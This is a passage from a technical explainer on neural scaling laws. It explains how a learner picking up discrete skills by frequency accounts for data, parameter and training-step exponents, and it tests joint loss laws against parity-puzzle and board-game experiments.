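Only the last row, where either of two skills is enough, changes the slope. The loss then falls as $D^{-2\beta}$, because the model makes an error only when it lacks both skills. With $\alpha = 0.1$, doubling the data removes 12% of the loss instead of 6%. If some examples depend on a single skill, though, they would eventually make up most of the loss and restore the slope $\beta$.

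### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A test that needs many skills at once can make smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, each training example teaches one skill, and each test question needs 100 skills. The success rate is below 1% after 100 training examples, 11% after 1,000, 50% after 10,000 and 80% after 100,000, while the unseen mass falls by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in examples. Marking the 100 skills separately would show steady progress. Michaud and colleagues cite an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many emergent abilities of language models are artefacts of the metric, and this example shows how that can happen.

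An ability can also depend on a fixed set of skills. For a one-example learner, the chance of having one skill of frequency $p$ rises from 10% to 90% as the training set grows 22-fold. If an ability needs ten skills of frequency $p$, the chance of having all ten makes the same rise as the training set grows only 2.9-fold. The rise also comes later, because a 50% chance of having all ten skills takes about four times as much data as a 50% chance of having one.

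This sharpening depends on the skills being about equally rare. Michaud and colleagues expect sudden improvement on a task if it depends on one skill or on several of similar rank, and gradual improvement if the skills differ widely in rank. A sudden improvement on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model has acquired only one new skill.

### Prerequisites

Some skills build on others. Suppose that a skill works only if its prerequisite is also in place, that each needs one example, and that the prerequisite is $c$ times as common as the skill. Compared with a list without prerequisites, the loss on the dependent skills rises by the factor

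$$1 + c^{-\beta} - (1+c)^{-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a prerequisite ten times as common as the skill, the loss is 1.5% higher than if skills were independent. The learner nearly always has the prerequisite by the time it encounters the skill, so skills are still learned in order of frequency. With a prerequisite ten times rarer than the skill, the loss is 3.2 times higher, because the learner has to wait for the prerequisite. The slope stays the same as long as the frequency ratio $c$ is constant. If the prerequisites' frequencies fall more steeply, as $k^{-(1+a)}$ with $a$ above $\alpha$, the data exponent becomes $\alpha/(1+a)$, just as it does when training and test frequencies differ.

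We might expect prerequisites to be more common than the skills that build on them, since every example that requires a skill also requires its prerequisites. Minniti and colleagues show that such a hierarchy can itself produce power-law frequencies. If every skill has two others that build directly on it, each required $1/2.3$ times as often as the skill it builds on, the number of skills doubles at each level while their frequency falls by a factor of 2.3. The frequencies then follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.2$.

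A task that requires a skill doesn't necessarily teach it, however. Long division uses subtraction, but a learner that sees only the final answer gets no separate feedback on the subtractions. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how much this matters with a variant of multitask sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the positions that belong to the puzzles those bits select. The inputs had 64 random bits, and the puzzles were four of four positions each and a composite that combined all 16 positions.

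When the training data contained the four simple puzzles and the composite in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite within two billion examples. None of 40 learned it when trained on the composite alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that a network trained on the mixture computes the four simple parities in its first layer and combines them in its second, so it doesn't have to learn a 16-position rule from scratch. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 19 of 40 runs and learned much more slowly.

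As with the simpler puzzles of Nam and colleagues, the data contained enough information long before gradient descent could use it. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, so about 50 composite examples are nearly enough to identify the rule. The number of examples that a skill needs can therefore depend on which other skills are in the data, and leaving easy material out of a dataset may also prevent a network from learning harder material. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and note that many specialised models train well on narrow data.

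In less extreme cases, a prerequisite helps but isn't necessary. Minniti and colleagues built a task in which parent puzzles are parities and each child puzzle is the NAND of its parent's answer and a new parity. They varied how often the children appeared as questions relative to their parents, and trained three networks at each setting. When the children were 1.1 times as common, the networks learned none of the 96 child puzzles before its parent. They learned 7 before their parents when the children were twice as common, and 73 when the children were five times as common. The networks evidently learned most of those 73 directly, without using the parent's answer.

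In a deeper hierarchy of 60 puzzles, learning time was almost inversely proportional to frequency, and each additional level added about 14% to it. If the number of puzzles doubles at each level, these increases compound to a factor that grows as the rank to the power 0.19. For skills that need more examples as they get rarer, the data exponent is $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\gamma)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, including $\gamma = 0.19$ lowers the exponent from 0.167 to 0.144, so small increases at each level can noticeably flatten the curve.

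Evidence from language models is similar but harder to interpret. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters performed on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones during training. One composite task was to put a verb into its "-ing" form and then write it in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Composite tasks mostly emerged after their components, and tasks reached a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

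A composite task can reach a fixed accuracy later than its component tasks even if a model learns the components separately. If the model performs each of two steps correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes both only 64% of the time, so the composite task reaches 80% later. A consistent order therefore doesn't establish that one skill helps a model learn another. The order also disappeared when Liu, Sun and colleagues defined emergence relative to each model's best score on the task. Removing the component tasks from the training data, as in the parity experiment, would be a stronger test.

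### Interference and transfer

The simplified learner of Nam and colleagues excludes any influence of one skill on another. Because each of its built-in skill functions is zero on every other puzzle, the training loss splits into separate terms,

$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_k d_k\,(S-R_k)^2,$$

where $d_k$ is again the number of examples of skill $k$, $R_k$ its strength and $S$ the target. Each skill also has its own two parameters. An example of one puzzle changes only the parameters for that puzzle, which is why a single example is enough if training lasts long enough.

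A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different skills. After a small gradient step on example $y$, the loss on another example $x$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_x, g_y\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients of the two losses. If the inner product is positive, learning from $y$ also improves the prediction on $x$, which is transfer. If it is negative, the two examples interfere. With separate parameters the product is zero.

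Minniti and colleagues measured such effects in a three-layer transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words. For each layer, they estimated how the training updates changed the loss on individual predictions. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, so updates that helped the training set as a whole made some predictions worse. Transfer outweighed interference in this task, but the same few words and rules recur in many numbers, and unrelated facts might share much less.

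*Physics of Skill Learning*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), models interference between skills geometrically. Each skill is a direction in parameter space, and the learner's level at the skill is the distance it has moved in that direction. If there are more skills than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so progress on one skill moves the learner forwards or backwards on others. In simulations with ten dimensions and up to 100 skills, the learner never acquired some skills and became worse than guessing at others, because the strongest skills moved it in the wrong direction.

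This helps explain why a network might treat a few rare examples as noise. A skill with 5 examples out of 10,000 supplies only 0.05% of the examples averaged in the gradient. If the skill shares parameters with common skills, ordinary fluctuations in how the network fits those skills can cancel its contribution. The network then learns much less from the five examples than a learner with separate parameters for each skill would.

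Giving rare skills more weight is difficult because nobody knows which examples contain them. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried using the loss as a guide when they trained GPT-2 small for 10,000 steps. Weighting each token by its loss for the first 2,000 steps sped up training, but doing so for longer reduced the gain or even slowed training down. A high loss can mean that the model hasn't learned a rare skill, but the researchers suspect that many of the high-loss tokens were unpredictable and gave the model nothing to learn.

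### The Domino model

Interference can also change how fast a network learns rare skills. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer puzzle would have taken ten times as long. It took about twice as long, and the network started making rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

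The cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the gradient improves at a tenth of the speed. A sign-based optimizer moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to set the direction. As long as the common skill's gradient is much larger than the rare skill's, it determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient almost disappears, so the rare skill's gradient determines the signs and the rare skill improves at full speed. Adam, the optimizer in the parity experiment, behaves partly like a sign-based one.

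In the strict Domino model, skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps $T$, and the tail formula gives a loss that falls as $T^{-\alpha}$. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assumed, the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Halving the loss with $\alpha = 1$ takes twice as many steps in the Domino model and four times as many under the older assumption. (*Physics of Skill Learning* uses $\alpha$ for the whole frequency exponent, so it gives these step exponents as $\alpha - 1$ and $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$.)

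Strict order requires each skill to be far more common than the next, which isn't true of a power law. With $\alpha = 1$, the skill at rank 101 is 98% as common as the one at rank 100. Liu, Liu and colleagues also propose a less strict version, the Resource model, in which skills compete for a shared capacity to learn. If $z_k$ is the fraction of skill $k$ still to be learned, then

$$\frac{dz_k}{dT} = -\eta_0\,\frac{p_k z_k}{N_0 + \sum_j p_j z_j}.$$

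The constant $\eta_0$ sets the overall speed, and $N_0$ represents capacity wasted on noise. In their simulations $N_0$ grew with the learning rate and with the noise in the gradients, and it was larger for small batches. Their solution has $z_k = e^{-c\,p_k}$, where $c$ increases during training and satisfies

$$\eta_0 T = \sum_k \left(1-e^{-c\,p_k}\right) + N_0\,c.$$

The sum is the formula for the expected number of distinct skills in $c$ random examples, so for a power law it grows as $c^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $c^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Without waste, $c$ grows as $T^{1+\alpha}$, so the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ even though many skills are learned at the same time. With any waste, the term $N_0\,c$ eventually dominates, so the step exponent is $\alpha$ early in training and returns to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ later.

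The experiments are consistent with behavior between the two predictions. In simulations of the geometric model, a sign-based optimizer gave a step exponent close to the Domino prediction, especially for large $\alpha$, while Adam gave smaller exponents. In networks trained on multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings gave exponents between the two predictions. Converting a measured step exponent into a frequency exponent therefore requires considering the optimizer.

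The faster exponent applies to training steps and can't hold indefinitely in a single pass over the data. If learning $n$ skills takes a number of steps proportional to $n$, and every batch has the same size, the number of examples seen is also proportional to $n$. The expected number of occurrences of the skill at rank $n$ is then proportional to $n \times n^{-(1+\alpha)} = n^{-\alpha}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Eventually the Domino schedule reaches skills that haven't yet appeared in the data, which no optimizer can learn from examples. For a fixed training set with enough training, the data exponent is still $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

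### Whether skills are discrete at all

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Predictions of most tokens improve gradually as models grow, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than many small hidden jumps.

A smooth average loss can hide jumps in individual skills. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity puzzles of different frequencies, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical puzzle. But parity puzzles are unusually likely to produce jumps, because knowing only some of the positions in a puzzle doesn't help to predict the answer. In contrast, a language model that knows little medicine can still predict many words better if it recognises that a sentence is about medicine.

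Their transformer for writing numbers in words is a less favourable case. They described its training with 13 units, each either on or off for a given prediction. These units accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in how training updates affected predictions, depending on the layer. Thirteen units without the on-or-off restriction, and with negative effects allowed, accounted for 75% to 79%. Many of the recovered units had a recognisable role, but the on-or-off description left much of the variation unexplained, even in a task with a short list of known rules.

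A more direct test would be to train several models of each size, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, and check whether the average loss on a token still drops abruptly. That average could be smooth even if the loss drops abruptly in every run, because the drops may come at slightly different points. The spread of losses across runs is more informative. If a token depends on one discrete skill, its losses near the transition should fall into a high group and a low group, whereas gradual learning should put most of them in between.

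Gradual learning usually gives the same data exponent $\beta$ as sudden learning, but the theory does need skills that are separate enough to have their own frequencies. If every example improved every prediction a little, skill frequencies would no longer predict the loss, and the formula would no longer be justified even if the measured curve were still a power law.

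## Separating the limit of data from model size and training time

The data exponent $\beta$ applies only when data is the limiting resource. A network can also miss a skill because it has too few parameters or because training ended too early. More data then helps less, and we can no longer infer the skill frequencies from the slope of the loss curve. The slope can match the predicted data exponent even when training time is the limit.

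### Limits from model size and training time

If a learner has mastered the $n$ most common skills, its reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, whatever stopped it at rank $n$. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $c$. A network with $N$ parameters then has room for $n = N/c$ skills, so

$$L(N) - L_\infty \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}.$$

The parameter exponent $\alpha$ is larger than the data exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ because a rare skill needs no more parameters than a common one, but more data is needed for it to appear. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the parameters removes half the reducible loss, while doubling the data removes 29%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two figures are nearly the same, at 6.7% and 6.1%.

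The number of skills learnable from the data grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, so the model can grow more slowly than the data. Ten times the data requires 8.1 times the parameters when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 3.2 times when $\alpha = 1$. If we increase the data but keep the model size fixed, the model eventually runs out of capacity for new skills and the loss curve flattens.

The number of skills a model can hold may grow more slowly than its parameter count $N$. Zou and colleagues let this number grow as $N^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ at most 1, which makes the parameter exponent $\gamma\alpha$. In their experiment on an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens with $\alpha = 0.5$, they measured $\gamma = 0.53$, which gives a parameter exponent of 0.27, below the data exponent of 1/3. On multitask sparse parity, Michaud and colleagues found parameter exponents below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and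 above it when $\alpha$ was large. They suspect that a network's size also affects how well it trains.

If learning a skill takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$, the same tail formula gives a step exponent of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. After $S$ steps, the network has learned the skills up to rank $n$, where $n^{1+\alpha}$ is proportional to $S$. The step exponent equals the data exponent, although this derivation doesn't involve the size of the training set.

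### How learning time depends on frequency

Michaud and colleagues measured learning times on multitask sparse parity with $\alpha = 0.4$. They counted a puzzle as learned once the network's average test loss on it fell below 0.1 bits. Learning time was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, so a puzzle ten times rarer took 6.5 times as long, rather than ten times. The loss fell as a power law in training steps with an exponent of about 0.45, while the predicted exponent was 0.29.

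The shorter learning times explain only part of the difference. If learning time is proportional to $p_k^{-\kappa}$, the same derivation gives a step exponent of $\beta/\kappa$, which is 0.35 for $\kappa = 0.81$. Even the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another in equal times, would give only 0.40. (It corresponds to $\kappa = 1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.71 here, so the measured 0.81 lies between strict order and independent learning.)

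The rest may arise because the task had only 500 puzzles, with no infinite tail of rarer ones to add to the loss. After the network has learned 10 of the 500, the remaining loss falls locally as $n^{-0.51}$ instead of $n^{-0.4}$, and after 50 it falls as $n^{-0.67}$. Combined with $\kappa = 0.81$, these slopes give step exponents of 0.45 and 0.59. The finite number of puzzles is therefore enough to explain the steeper curve, though Michaud and colleagues attribute it to learning times.

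Zou and colleagues predict a much larger $\kappa$, at least 2. In their model, the error on a skill shrinks only when an example of that skill appears, and each example of a rare skill shrinks it by a smaller fraction. They derived this for gradient descent in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, and measured 2.03 in their artificial task. The step exponent is then about half the data exponent. Since $\kappa$ can be 0.81 in one network and 2 in another, we need to measure it for the optimizer and architecture in use.

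### One pass over fresh data

Large language models are often trained on most of their text only once. The number of examples is then the batch size times the number of steps, so at a fixed batch size, using more data also means training for more steps. If $\kappa = 1$, the number of skills that can be learned from the data and the number that can be learned in the available training time both grow as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, so their ratio stays constant. The same limit therefore applies to small and large runs, and we can't identify it by extending the curve.

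With other values of $\kappa$, the limits eventually separate. In long runs, training time falls further behind and becomes the limit if $\kappa = 2$, while data becomes the limit if $\kappa = 0.81$.

In the parity experiment, the number of examples of a puzzle that the network had seen by the time it learned the puzzle was proportional to $p_k \times p_k^{-0.81} = p_k^{0.19}$, so a puzzle ten times rarer took about 35% fewer examples. Because these counts differed, a fixed example threshold did not determine when the network learned each puzzle.

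We can also halve the batch size, which doubles the number of steps on the same examples. If the loss falls after we retune the learning rate, the original run had too few steps for the model to learn everything it could from the data.

This ambiguity affects how we interpret comparisons between architectures. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. To explain the results, it extends the model of Michaud and colleagues by assuming that each architecture can express only some skills compactly. The others may need more parameters and more examples, or may never be learned fully. Under these assumptions, the paper derives the same two exponents, $\alpha$ for parameters when tokens are unlimited and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for tokens when parameters are unlimited. A more expressive architecture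 changes the constants in the loss curve, and possibly the floor, but neither exponent.

Their measurements are consistent with this. The exponents of the two architectures were statistically indistinguishable, while the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. In a larger comparison, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed 35% fewer tokens than a similar transformer to reach the same loss on web text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid needs fewer examples per skill. But when every step uses fresh tokens, a model that needs the same number of examples but learns faster per step would also have a lower data coefficient.

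### Repeated passes

Training on the same text again gives a network more practice on the skills in that text but adds no new skills, so the $D$ in the data law should be the number of unique examples, $U$.

Repetition can still lower the loss considerably. Suppose that learning a fact takes $\tau$ exposures and that seeing an example again helps as much as seeing a new one. With $P$ passes, the fact then has to occur only $\tau/P$ times in the training set. More passes lower the loss until $P$ reaches $\tau$, when one occurrence is enough, and further passes have no effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, repetition can cut the reducible loss by at most about half. If we use the same number of passes at every dataset size, the data exponent stays at $\beta$.

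Rules are different because a repeated example gives no new evidence about the rule. In sparse parity, a repeat doesn't rule out any more sets of positions. It can only give gradient descent more time to find the rule that the examples already determine.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* shows how much repeating the data can lower the loss. One pass over 100 million tokens takes only about 380 steps at the batch size used there. After one pass, a model with 72 million parameters had a loss of 4.87 nats and one with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.30. With carefully tuned settings, the smaller model reached 3.62 after 32 passes and the larger one reached 3.34 after 16. The larger model did better only with repeated passes, so too little training, rather than too little data or too small a model, limited the single-pass results.

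More passes can also make a network overfit, which means that it learns accidental details of its training set and predicts new text worse. Repeated examples don't harm Hutter's table. The usual remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. With a conventional weight decay of 0.1 and the best number of passes, a model with 140 million parameters reached a loss of 3.95. With a weight decay of 0.8 and a retuned learning rate, it reached 3.47. An experiment with too little weight decay would therefore overstate how much loss the lack of data causes.

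Even the tuned models did not extract everything from their data. Training them on a copy of each text with randomly masked tokens, alongside the original, lowered the loss further. For very large models trained on 200 to 400 million unique tokens, the gain was equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as many.

Overfitting also affected the data experiments of Michaud and colleagues. They recorded the loss at the point in training where the average test loss was lowest. At that point, the network had not yet learned some of the puzzles it could learn from its training set. When they also counted puzzles learned later in training, the number learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, as predicted. The recorded loss still fell faster with $D$ than predicted when $\alpha$ was small. They think early stopping may be the cause, although the finite list of puzzles would also steepen the curve.

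### Combining the limits

Zou and colleagues take the reducible loss to be roughly the largest of the losses that each limit would cause alone, so relaxing any limit other than the tightest has no effect.

They use this rule to explain two conflicting recommendations for dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional compute for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded from their work on a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow at similar rates. If compute is proportional to $N \times D$ and we balance the parameter limit against the data limit, the best model size grows as compute to the power $1/(2+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ this exponent is 0.48, close to the 0.5 that corresponds to the equal split the Chinchilla researchers recommended.

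The explanation of Kaplan's advice works less well. Zou and colleagues attribute the advice to a balance between model size and training steps. With $\kappa = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this balance gives an exponent of 0.31, so models should grow more slowly than under the Chinchilla recommendation, but Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing them faster. The balance gives the wrong order for every $\kappa$ above 1, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

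A sharp switch between limits is also unrealistic for a network that is short of both room and data. The Quanta law, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* builds from a more recent article by Michaud, uses a smoother rule. It adds the reciprocals of the numbers of skills that each limit would allow, so if the model has room for a million skills and the data can teach a million, the network learns half a million. This gives

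$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the fitted floor and $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. (This $A$ is not the constant in the skill frequencies.) With unlimited data the law reduces to the parameter law, and with an unlimited model it reduces to the data law. The rare-skills theory fixes these two extremes but doesn't determine how to join them.

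The same paper therefore proposes SoftQ, which adds a sharpness parameter $\rho$:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the Quanta law. As $\rho$ grows, the formula approaches the rule of Zou and colleagues, in which only the tightest limit counts. Setting $\rho = \alpha$ makes the outer power 1, so the two losses add up. The Chinchilla law has this additive form, but with two separately fitted exponents.

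These formulas also show how much an unsuitable model can distort a data curve. Under SoftQ and the Quanta law, the local slope of the reducible loss against $U$ is $\beta$ times the data term's share of the bracket. Where the two terms are equal, the slope is half of $\beta$. Under the Quanta law, the slope is within 10% of $\beta$ only if the model has room for at least nine times as many skills as can be learned from the data.

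### Testing the joint laws

To compare the laws, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens of web text. They tuned the number of passes over the data, the weight decay and the learning rate for each of the 20 combinations, and the best settings used 16 to 64 passes. They also fitted the laws to results from separate experiments by Kim and colleagues. The table gives the typical error of each fit in nats per token. It also gives the ratio of the reducible loss to the loss that either limit would cause alone, when both limits would cause the same loss.

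| Joint law | Fitted constants | Factor where limits are equal | Error on all 20 results | Error predicting 400 million tokens from less data | Error on Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 2 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | $2^{\alpha}$ | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | $2^{\alpha/\rho}$ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Chinchilla law fails because it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the experiments, larger models gained more. When the researchers fitted the law to the smaller datasets and predicted the results for 400 million tokens, the predicted loss for the smallest model was 0.06 nats too low, because that model benefited less from the additional data than the law predicted.

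The Quanta law succeeds despite having one constant fewer than the Chinchilla law. The comparison supports the idea that model size limits the benefit of data, but it is weaker evidence that the two exponents are $\alpha$ and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, because none of the compared laws combines SoftQ's coupling with two independent exponents. If adding a free exponent to SoftQ barely improved the fit, that would be better evidence for the predicted relation between the exponents.

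According to the fitted SoftQ law, the two limits are equal at about 170 million unique tokens for the 72-million-parameter model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they are equal at about 5 billion tokens, well beyond the range of the experiment. At 400 million tokens, the local slope is 35% of $\beta$ for the smallest model and 86% for the largest. A data exponent estimated from this slope would therefore be far too low for the smallest model and somewhat low even for the largest.

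### How far to trust the fitted floor

For an unlimited model, the fitted SoftQ law becomes

$$L = 0.306 + 2.249\,U^{-0.125},$$

with $U$ in billions of tokens. A loss of 0.306 nats would mean giving the actual next token a probability of 74%, as a geometric average. This seems too high for something as unpredictable as web text.

The estimate is also unstable. When the researchers left out the results for 400 million tokens, SoftQ's fitted floor dropped to 0.000002, but the law predicted those results to within about 0.006 nats. Fitted to the results of Kim and colleagues, SoftQ gave a floor of 2.44 and an $\alpha$ of 0.59 instead of 0.14. The Chinchilla law, fitted to the same 20 results as SoftQ, gave a floor of 2.11.

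A fourfold range of data is too narrow to separate the floor from the exponent. Over that range, the reducible part of the curve above falls by only 16%. A curve with a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.22 matches the curve above at 100 and 400 million tokens and differs from it by at most 0.008 nats in between, about the typical error of the SoftQ fit. An exponent of 0.22 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.28$, twice the fitted value. The results for different model sizes also constrain the floor, but only through the assumed form of the law.

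This uncertainty has little effect within the measured range but a large one far beyond it. For an unlimited model, SoftQ and the Chinchilla law give losses of 2.83 and 2.81 nats at 400 million tokens, but 1.26 and 2.18 nats at a trillion. The SoftQ fit is therefore useful for interpolation and for predictions slightly beyond the data, but its floor of 0.306 does not measure how unpredictable text is, and its exponent of 0.125 is not a reliable estimate of $\beta$.

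### Finding the limit in a given run

To find out which limit applies to a run, we change one resource at a time and compare the losses.

1. Train longer on the same examples, retuning the weight decay and learning rate. A clear fall in test loss means that training time was a limit. For a single-pass run, this can be a second pass or the same pass with smaller batches.
2. Once longer training no longer helps, double the model size on the same data and tune the training again. A fall in test loss now indicates a lack of capacity.
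3. Replace repeated text with new text while keeping the model and the number of steps fixed, for example by replacing 16 passes over 100 million tokens with 4 passes over 400 million. Training time is then the same in both runs, so a fall in loss comes from the greater variety of the data.
4. Repeat these comparisons at the smallest and largest dataset sizes, and fit the data exponent only over the range where longer training and larger models make little difference.

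The floor cancels when we subtract one loss from another, so these comparisons don't require an estimate of it. But when $\alpha$ is small, the losses must be measured precisely. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$ and the model can hold nine times as many skills as it can learn from the data. Under the Quanta law, doubling the unique data lowers the reducible loss by 5.3%, while doubling the model lowers it by 0.5%. Random variation between training runs could hide the effect of doubling the model, so each comparison needs several runs with different random seeds.

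When the data is repeated, the training loss gives a first indication of what limits the model and takes less compute to check. If the model predicts its training text much better than new text, it probably has too little data or too little weight decay. If it predicts both about equally badly, it is more likely that the model is too small or was trained too little. This check doesn't work when training makes only one pass through the data, because the model predicts each example before training on it.

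In artificial tasks, we can look at each skill directly. A learner limited by data fails only on skills with too few training examples. If training time is the limit, the learner also fails on some skills with enough examples, but learns them when training continues. If capacity is the limit, it keeps failing on those skills however long it trains.

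## Measuring the exponents in artificial tasks and language models

We can use a measured data exponent to test the theory only if we know the skill frequencies from another source. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenter sets them, and in board games, we can count how often each position occurs. In language, we have to identify the skills before we can count how often they occur. The measurements are most reliable for sparse parity and least reliable for language.

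### Parity puzzles with a known exponent

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 to 5 million examples of the parity task, again with 500 puzzles and $\alpha = 0.4$. The theory predicts a data exponent of 0.29 for this $\alpha$. Every run used the same random seed and the same network, which had one hidden layer wide enough that capacity did not limit performance. They then repeated the experiment with other values of $\alpha$.

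The network learned each puzzle only when the training set exceeded a rough threshold size, which was generally smaller for common puzzles than for rare ones. The number of puzzles learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, but for small $\alpha$ the loss fell faster than predicted. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to early stopping of networks trained without regularization.

With 500 puzzles and $\alpha = 0.4$, we calculate that the constant $A$ is 0.345, so the most common puzzle makes up about a third of the examples. The rarest has a frequency of 0.000057, or one in 17,000, so we expect it to occur about 0.6 times in the smallest training set and 290 times in the largest.

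A learner that needs only one example of each puzzle could learn this task easily. The smallest training set contains about 383 of the 500 puzzles, and the missing ones make up only 1.2% of the total probability. With 100,000 examples, the learner would probably have seen every puzzle, and its loss would be zero from there on. There would be no power law over most of the range.

The network learned far more slowly. If the number of puzzles learned grows as $D^{0.71}$, it rises about 85-fold over a 500-fold range of data. A network that learned at most 500 puzzles from the largest training set therefore learned at most about six from the smallest, which contained 383. The sixth most common puzzle occurs about 280 times in the smallest set, so the network must need at least a few hundred examples to learn a puzzle. This is consistent with the threshold of about 800 that Nam and colleagues found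 for similar puzzles. The experiment therefore supports the version of the theory with a threshold and rules out one-example learning for this network.

The finite list of puzzles may explain the steep loss curves without early stopping. With a threshold of 800 examples per puzzle, the network learns about three puzzles from 10,000 examples and 240 from 5 million, and the combined frequency of the unlearned puzzles falls from 0.46 to 0.024. The average slope is then 0.47 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the list omits the many rarer puzzles that an infinite list would have after rank 500. With $\alpha = 1$, the same calculation gives 0.50, which matches the prediction because almost no probability lies beyond rank 500. The finite list therefore produces large deviations only when $\alpha$ is small, as reported.

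Early stopping may still contribute. To separate the two causes, we could add weight decay and compare the measured loss with the curve calculated for exactly 500 puzzles. The number of puzzles learned is a better test of the theory here than the loss, because the end of the list hardly affects it until the network has learned most of the puzzles.

### Zipf's law in board games

Board games are an intermediate case because nobody chooses how often positions occur, but a computer can count them. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position came up while training networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0.

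This power law comes mostly from the rules of the game. Suppose that every position allows $b$ moves, that players choose among them at random, and that no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After $t$ moves there are $b^t$ possible positions, each reached in a fraction $b^{-t}$ of games. The number of more common positions is also roughly proportional to $b^t$, so a position's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. The curve for this idealized game is a staircase with one step per turn. Neumann and Gros found that the real rules smooth out most of the steps, even when the moves are random. Earlier studies had found power laws in the openings that human players choose in chess and Go, and the AlphaZero results suggest that human preferences don't cause them.

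The networks also learned positions in order of frequency. In Connect Four, they predicted the winner most accurately for the most common positions and steadily less accurately for rarer ones. Frequency evidently mattered more than difficulty, since common positions occur early in the game and are the hardest to analyse. The time a conventional search program needed to solve a position fell exponentially with its frequency rank.

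But the error rose smoothly with rank, whereas the simplest form of the theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions are not independent skills, since a network that has learned to judge one position can probably judge thousands of similar ones.

Neumann and Gros's exponents cannot be used to test the formula for $\beta$. They use a single letter for the whole exponent, which is $1+\alpha$ in the formula's notation, so values of 0.8 to 1.0 correspond to an $\alpha$ between $-0.2$ and 0, where the formula gives a data exponent of zero or less. Their scaling laws also describe playing strength as a function of model size, not loss as a function of data.

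They could, however, change the frequencies and measure how the scaling law changed, which is impossible with natural text. They did this by adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly moves are chosen. At low temperatures the same popular games recur, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fall more steeply. The exponent that relates playing strength to model size changed along with the frequency exponent. Temperature hardly affected the quality of the moves across the range used for this comparison, so they conclude that the change in frequencies caused the change in scaling. The theory predicts a linear relation between the two exponents, but the measured relation was not linear. At the lowest temperatures, the popular positions made up 75% to 90% of all those visited, so it is unclear how much the tail matters there.

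In two other games, Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with model size and then fell. Both games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common, although they matter little for winning. The larger networks predicted these late positions better and the important early ones worse. Loss can therefore keep improving on the most frequent examples while performance at the task declines, because frequent skills are not always useful.

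### Finding skills by clustering gradients

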